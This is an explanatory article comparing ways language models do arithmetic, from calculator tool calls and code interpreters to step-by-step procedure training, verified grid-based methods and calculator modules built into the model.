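Testing a model without a calculator shows whether a faulty one is worse than none. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) reports a version of this comparison in a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K. The model got 83.0% right with a correct calculator, 52.0% when the calculator returned no useful information and 14.0% when it returned wrong results. The middle figure shows that the model did much better with no useful result than with a wrong one. The prompt and tool stayed the same throughout, which isolates the effect of the returned number. A developer deciding whether to offer a calculator should instead compare against a run with the tool removed completely, because a tool's mere presence can change a model's answers.

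The three scores also show how unreliable a calculator can be before it does more harm than good. Call them A₀ without the tool, A₁ with a correct one and A₂ with a faulty one. If the tool returns wrong results on a share q of questions, using it pays when

(1 − q) × A₁ + q × A₂ > A₀, or q < (A₁ − A₀) / (A₁ − A₂)

For the pilot, the limit is 31 / 69, or about 45%. For a stronger model that gets 97% right alone, 99.5% with a correct calculator and 60% with a faulty one, the limit would fall to 2.5 / 39.5, or about 6%. The developer should therefore repeat the test after changing either the model or the tool.

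## Teaching the model to calculate without outside help

Ben Slama and Armetta object that a model that delegates arithmetic to tools never learns the procedure and can do only what its tools cover. The first claim is true of any tool, but the second depends on the tool.

### What a fixed list of functions leaves out

Suppose a model can call only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It has no square root function for the poster problem, but it can approximate the root of 1.8398 with the functions it has. It can guess 1.4, divide 1.8398 by 1.4 to get 1.3141, and average the two numbers to get 1.3571. A second round gives 1.3564, which is right to four decimal places. But this takes six calls, five of which need an earlier result, and models handle long chains of such calls badly. So with a fixed list of functions, the model can do what the developer foresaw, plus whatever it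 can build from those functions in a few steps.

The claim is much weaker for a code interpreter. Python can express any procedure a computer can run, so the limits are memory, running time and the model's ability to write the program. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu) gives two proofs that an interpreter extends what a model can do.

The first proof concerns a function whose outputs look random, like a cryptographic hash function. A model that can run the function as a tool gets the output every time, while a model without the tool can only guess, with a 1 in 2ᵐ chance of being right when the output has m bits. This proof has little bearing on arithmetic, because a product isn't random and a model can work it out in writing.

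The second proof is about length and applies more directly. Written working gets longer as the calculation grows, while the length of a program hardly changes, so for any limit on the length of the text, some problems are so large that only the program fits. Multiplying two 1,000-digit numbers by long multiplication takes a million single-digit products, but a call to a program needs little more than the 2,000 digits of the numbers.

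Both proofs show only that the model could find a solution, not that it will. They also assume that a model with a tool can do everything it could do without one, by ignoring the tool. But in practice, just offering a tool can lower a model's accuracy.

Lin and Xu also tested Qwen3-8B with and without Python on 512 difficult olympiad problems, with 256 attempts at each. Of all the problems, 15.4% were solved only by the version with Python and 1.8% only by the text-only version. Even on the most abstract problems, where code seems least useful, the version with Python solved about 9 percentage points more. However, it had gone through extra training, and the text-only version may not have, so the tool may not account for the whole difference.

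The objection still applies to an interpreter in one respect, because the model doesn't learn to calculate. This matters when the tool is down or returns a wrong result.

### Four subtasks and a 42% score

Ben Slama and Armetta tried to teach the procedure itself. They trained Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta with 3 billion parameters, to multiply a number of four to six digits by a single digit. They broke the task into four subtasks:

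- multiplying two digits, with all 100 possible pairs as examples
- adding a carry to the product, with 1,000 examples
- extracting the digit at a given position in a number, with 5,000 examples
- writing a digit to the left of a number, with 5,000 examples

The model learned these in stages. The last stage used 1,800 complete multiplications written out in words, and the researchers kept another 200 for testing. For 47,323 × 3, the procedure runs as follows:

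| Digit | Times 3 | Plus carry | Digit to write | New carry | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 69 |
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 969 |
| 7 | 21 | 21 | 1 | 2 | 1969 |
| 4 | 12 | 14 | 4 | 1 | 41969 |

Writing the last carry on the left gives 141,969. The model wrote several lines of text for each row of this table and often stopped before the end, so the researchers' software prompted it to continue until it produced a closing sentence or reached ten rounds.

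The trained model got 42.1% of the multiplications right, compared with 13.5% when the researchers trained the same model on complete multiplications without the subtasks. With about 200 test problems, the gap is far too large to be chance. The subtasks may not explain all of it, because Ben Slama and Armetta don't report whether the model trained without them also got repeated prompts.

Both scores are far below the 100% that the same researchers "often" reached by calling an outside service. The trained model also solves only part of a long multiplication. Calculating 47,323 × 19,223 would take five such products and then their sum. If the model got each product right 42.1% of the time, it would get all five right about 1% of the time.

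A developer who runs the trained model locally doesn't need an outside service or have to send data to one. Training took under two hours on one GPU. But the model writes far more text than a tool call would need. The experiment also doesn't show the generalisation needed to answer the objection, because the test numbers had four to six digits, like the training numbers.

### Why near-perfect steps made a poor whole

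After the subtask training, the model scored 99.81% on multiplying and adding digits, 99% on extracting them and 99.53% on writing them to the left of a number. If each digit of the longer number needs one of each operation, and the errors are independent, the chance of handling one digit correctly is

0.9981 × 0.9981 × 0.99 × 0.9953 ≈ 0.982

For a five-digit number this gives 91%. The model also has to split each sum into a digit to write and a carry. Counting those as two more extractions lowers the figure to 82%. The actual score of 42.1% corresponds to 84% per digit, so most of the loss comes from combining the steps.

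The training data suggest two reasons. First, the extraction examples count digits from the left, so the third digit of 393721 is 3, while the complete multiplications count from the right, so digit 1 of 5847 is 7. Second, the examples of writing a digit on the left use numbers of four to six digits, but the result in a complete multiplication starts empty and has one, two and then three digits before it reaches that length. The model was therefore trained on slightly different skills from the ones it needed, and it had only 1,800 complete examples to correct them.

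The length of the text probably also causes errors, because by the fifth digit the model has to find the latest carry and partial result among dozens of similar lines. Ben Slama and Armetta don't break down the errors, so it is unclear which of these problems matters most.

### Multiplying without written working

Language models learn some arithmetic from ordinary text. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a spiral. The models add by rotating one number's position by the amount of the other, just as moving a clock's hour hand forward six hours from 8 brings it to 2. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes a general-purpose addition module inside Llama 3.1 8B that works on circular representations of numbers.

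Such representations lose precision as numbers grow. The programmer Alvaro Videla tested subtraction in *Arithmetic Without Numbers* (2026), with 30 problems at each length. The model got 96.7% right with six digits, 63.3% with ten and 6.7% with 24. In another test it had to continue a sequence of consecutive 15-digit numbers. The number after 314582706999999 is 314582707000000, but the model's most common error in cases like this was to repeat the previous number.

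Bai and colleagues found training methods that work for multiplying short numbers. With ordinary training, their small transformer got almost no products right, although about 81% of the individual digits were correct. They then trained the same network on examples with written working, and removed eight tokens of it after each pass through the data. By the end, the training examples contained only the question and the answer, and the network got every test product right.

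The researchers found that this network's first layer multiplies pairs of digits and stores the products at earlier positions in the text. Its second layer collects the products needed for each digit of the answer. The network never learned this arrangement with ordinary training.

A simpler remedy worked almost as well. Bai and colleagues also trained the network to predict the running total of each column, including the carry, and it reached 99% accuracy. In the ten-thousands column of 47,323 × 19,223, for example, the running total is 59.

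A network like this can multiply without calling an outside service or writing out its working. But the second target is specific to multiplication, and the networks were tested only on four-digit factors. They also wrote the answer starting with its lowest digit, while a chatbot starts with the highest.

To handle longer numbers, a model needs a step it can repeat without accumulating errors. Wei trained transformers to perform a single step of multiplication on a grid. They learned that step perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it many times, because how they weigh the cells depends on the size of the grid. Wei's own network rounds every cell to a whole number after each step, which removes small errors before they build up. That network is not a language model, so a chatbot would have to call it like any other tool.

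### Showing the model one step at a time

Writing each step as text has a similar effect to rounding, since a written digit can be 5 or 6 but not 5.3. *Executing Arithmetic* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2024) combines this effect with a way of avoiding long text. Its method imitates a Turing machine, a theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape and chooses its next move from the current symbol and its current state.

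To add 45 and 67, the model first rewrites the numbers with the lowest digit first. After it adds the units, the text contains the digits of both numbers, markers at the tens column, a carry of 1, the result so far (2) and a command for the next move. The model then writes the next version of this text, in which the result is 2, 1 and the carry is again 1. Software passes only the new version back to the model, so the model never has to search through its earlier working. This repeats until the model reaches a halting state.

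Lai and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and trained a separate set of add-on weights for each operation:

| Operation | Step by step | Same model, trained on answers only | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, 10 digits | 99.6% | 64.8% | 94.0% |
| Addition, 100 digits | 98.6% | 0.0% | 43.0% |
| Subtraction, 100 digits | 98.0% | 0.0% | 71.6% |
| Multiplication, one factor up to 15 | 99.3% | 61.8% | 97.7% |

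The model usually calculated correctly and made more of its errors when converting the question into the step format. It also tended to add or drop digits in repeating patterns such as 999 or 456456.

The multiplication score covers only easy problems, because the method multiplies by repeated addition and Lai and colleagues limited the second number to 15. Finding 47,323 × 19,223 this way would take 19,223 additions and more than 100,000 steps. The model's success rate on 100-digit sums suggests about one error in every 25,000 steps, so it would finish that calculation without an error only about 2% of the time. Multiplying digit by digit would take far fewer steps.

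This method needs no outside service and sends no data to a third party, but it is slower than a tool call because a 100-digit addition takes about a hundred separate requests to the model instead of one round trip. Lai and colleagues add that the key-value cache helps little, because parts of the text change position at every step.

### Checking 2,446 cases to cover every length

*Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) uses ordinary pencil-and-paper procedures and shows the model even less at each step. The model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, has 0.8 billion parameters and can process images. It receives a picture of three squares from a grid, which in addition contain a carry and the two digits below it. The model outputs the digit to write, the new carry and, in the other procedures, the next operation. Software writes these on the grid and moves to the next squares, but doesn't calculate any digits of the result.

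Because the model sees so little, it can meet only a limited number of cases. In an addition, the carry is either blank or 1, and each of the other two squares is blank or one of ten digits, so there are 2 × 11 × 11 = 242 possible pictures. Adding two 1,000-digit numbers uses the same 242 pictures as adding two short ones. All the operations together, including those for multiplication, division and square roots, use 2,446 pictures.

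Mohsenvand trained the model until it answered all of these correctly, then checked them all on the laptop that would run it. A proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, shows that any model that passes this check is exact for numbers of any length. The proof assumes that the surrounding software lays out the digits and orders the steps correctly.

The guarantee also has to hold despite small numerical differences between machines. On the laptop, the model's score for the correct token was always at least 3.02 points above its score for any other, so the answer cannot change if each score shifts by less than 1.51 points. The check took 3.5 minutes on the laptop and has to be repeated for a different graphics processor.

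Mohsenvand also proved that no finite set of tests can give such a guarantee if the model can read its earlier steps, as it does in ordinary written reasoning. For any such set, one can construct a network that passes every test but fails on a longer problem. The proof doesn't show that real models fail in this way.

The small model correctly answered all 220 test problems, which included sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of up to 20 digits. GPT-6.1 Sol, the best of ten other models, got 217 right while reasoning at length, and all three of its errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. Qwen3.5-0.8B got 23 right without the new training. The three-problem lead over GPT-6.1 Sol is too small to mean much, so the guarantee is the more important result.

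The main drawback is speed. Each step takes about 0.1 seconds on the laptop, and multiplying 123,456 by 654,321 takes about 6.5 seconds, roughly 90,000 times as long as the 0.07 milliseconds a calculator needs. The model can also still set up the wrong calculation. A version trained for conversation pauses and writes a short program for the grid, much as it would call a tool, and its program was correct for 92.8% of word problems in one test. The extra training also damaged other skills, and accuracy on 1,069 GSM8K problems that Mohsenvand had not used during development fell from 54.9% to 49.1%.

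The system shows that a language model can carry out the procedure itself. Its other benefits, working without an outside service and keeping the numbers on the user's machine, are also available with a local calculator.

### Building the calculator into the model

Another approach does the arithmetic with ordinary code inside the model, so the model no longer has to write a call. Dietz and Klakow (2025), in *IGC*, inserted a module called the Integrated Gated Calculator after the first layer of Llama 3.1 8B. When the user's message ends, a trained component reads the two numbers and the operation from the model's internal state. Fixed code on the GPU calculates the result, and another trained component adds it to the internal state from which the model writes its answer.

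The fixed code complicates training. Training normally works backwards from a wrong answer and slightly adjusts each part of the network, but it can't adjust a calculator or pass a correction back through one. Dietz and Klakow therefore trained the first component separately by giving it the correct numbers and operation for each example.

They tested the result on BigBench Arithmetic, a benchmark with numbers of up to five digits. Google's much larger PaLM got only a few examples in its prompt, while both versions of Llama had extra training:

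| Operation | Llama 8B, ordinary extra training | Llama 8B with the module | PaLM 535B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 95% | 99% | 94% |
| Subtraction | 88% | 99% | 96% |
| Multiplication | 22% | 99% | 91% |
| Division | 75% | 98% | 97% |

The calculator is exact, so the remaining 1% to 2% must come from picking out the wrong numbers or writing the result incorrectly. Ordinary tool calls fail at the same two steps.

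The module removes the need for an outside service, along with the round trip and the tokens each call uses. But the developer needs access to the model's weights and two to four days of training on a GPU. The module also limits the length of its numbers, to ten digits in the tested version, so it could calculate 47,323 × 19,223 but not the product of two 12-digit numbers. Each training example needed only one calculation, and Dietz and Klakow leave word problems to future work. The model still doesn't learn to multiply, because the module is ordinary calculator code built into it.

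*ArthModel* (2023) describes an earlier design, based on Meta's LLaMA. One copy of the model writes the calculation as a formula with each operator after its numbers, so 3 + 5 becomes `3 5 +`. A small network converts this into numbers and passes them to the arithmetic functions of the software that runs the model. The system adds the result to the prompt, and another copy of the model writes the answer.

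Because one formula can contain several operations, this design could in principle avoid nested calls. The whole invoice could be written as `12 38.50 * 7 119.95 * + 3 1249.00 * + 1.2 *`. But the draft paper reports no accuracy figures and no tests on questions in ordinary language. The model still has to write the formula, and a local calculator can evaluate it without a trained network.

In *OccamLLM*, Dugan, Jimenez Beneto and colleagues also aim for exact arithmetic in a single generation step. They argue that having a model write code is slow and less secure, and that further training can make the model lose existing skills. The drop on GSM8K in Mohsenvand's experiment is an example of such a loss. The security argument hardly applies to a local calculator that accepts only numbers and four operations.

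Videla's project, Rune, aimed to correct the model while it was writing. The software would detect a calculation in the model's internal state, work out the exact result, write it back into that state and let the model continue. Posch (2026), in *How LLMs Can Be Assisted To Do Arithmetic Correctly*, reported that the attempt "sort-of worked, but was deemed a failure."

Writing the result back into the model's internal state was the step that failed. In Videla's tests, it was no more accurate than raising the score of the correct next token, and it disturbed the surrounding text more. For example, if the question asks for the greatest common divisor of 84 and 36, it is easy to make the model more likely to write "12" at the right moment, but much harder to change its internal state so that it also explains and formats the answer consistently.

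Videla trained small programs to recover the operation and the two numbers from a Llama model's internal state, without access to the text of the question, and passed the operation and numbers to Python. On school-style questions from a public dataset, this method got 99.2% of divisions with remainder right, compared with about 18% for the model alone. It also got every greatest common divisor right, compared with about 50%, and 98% of least common multiples, compared with about 1%. It never started a calculation on 10,200 test passages that contained numbers but didn't call for one.

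With this method the model doesn't have to write a tool call, so it can't omit one or use the wrong format. However, the arithmetic still runs in an external tool, and the developer needs access to the model's internal state. The trained programs work only for the Llama model on which Videla developed them. The same approach failed on a Qwen model, so a developer would have to build new programs for each model.
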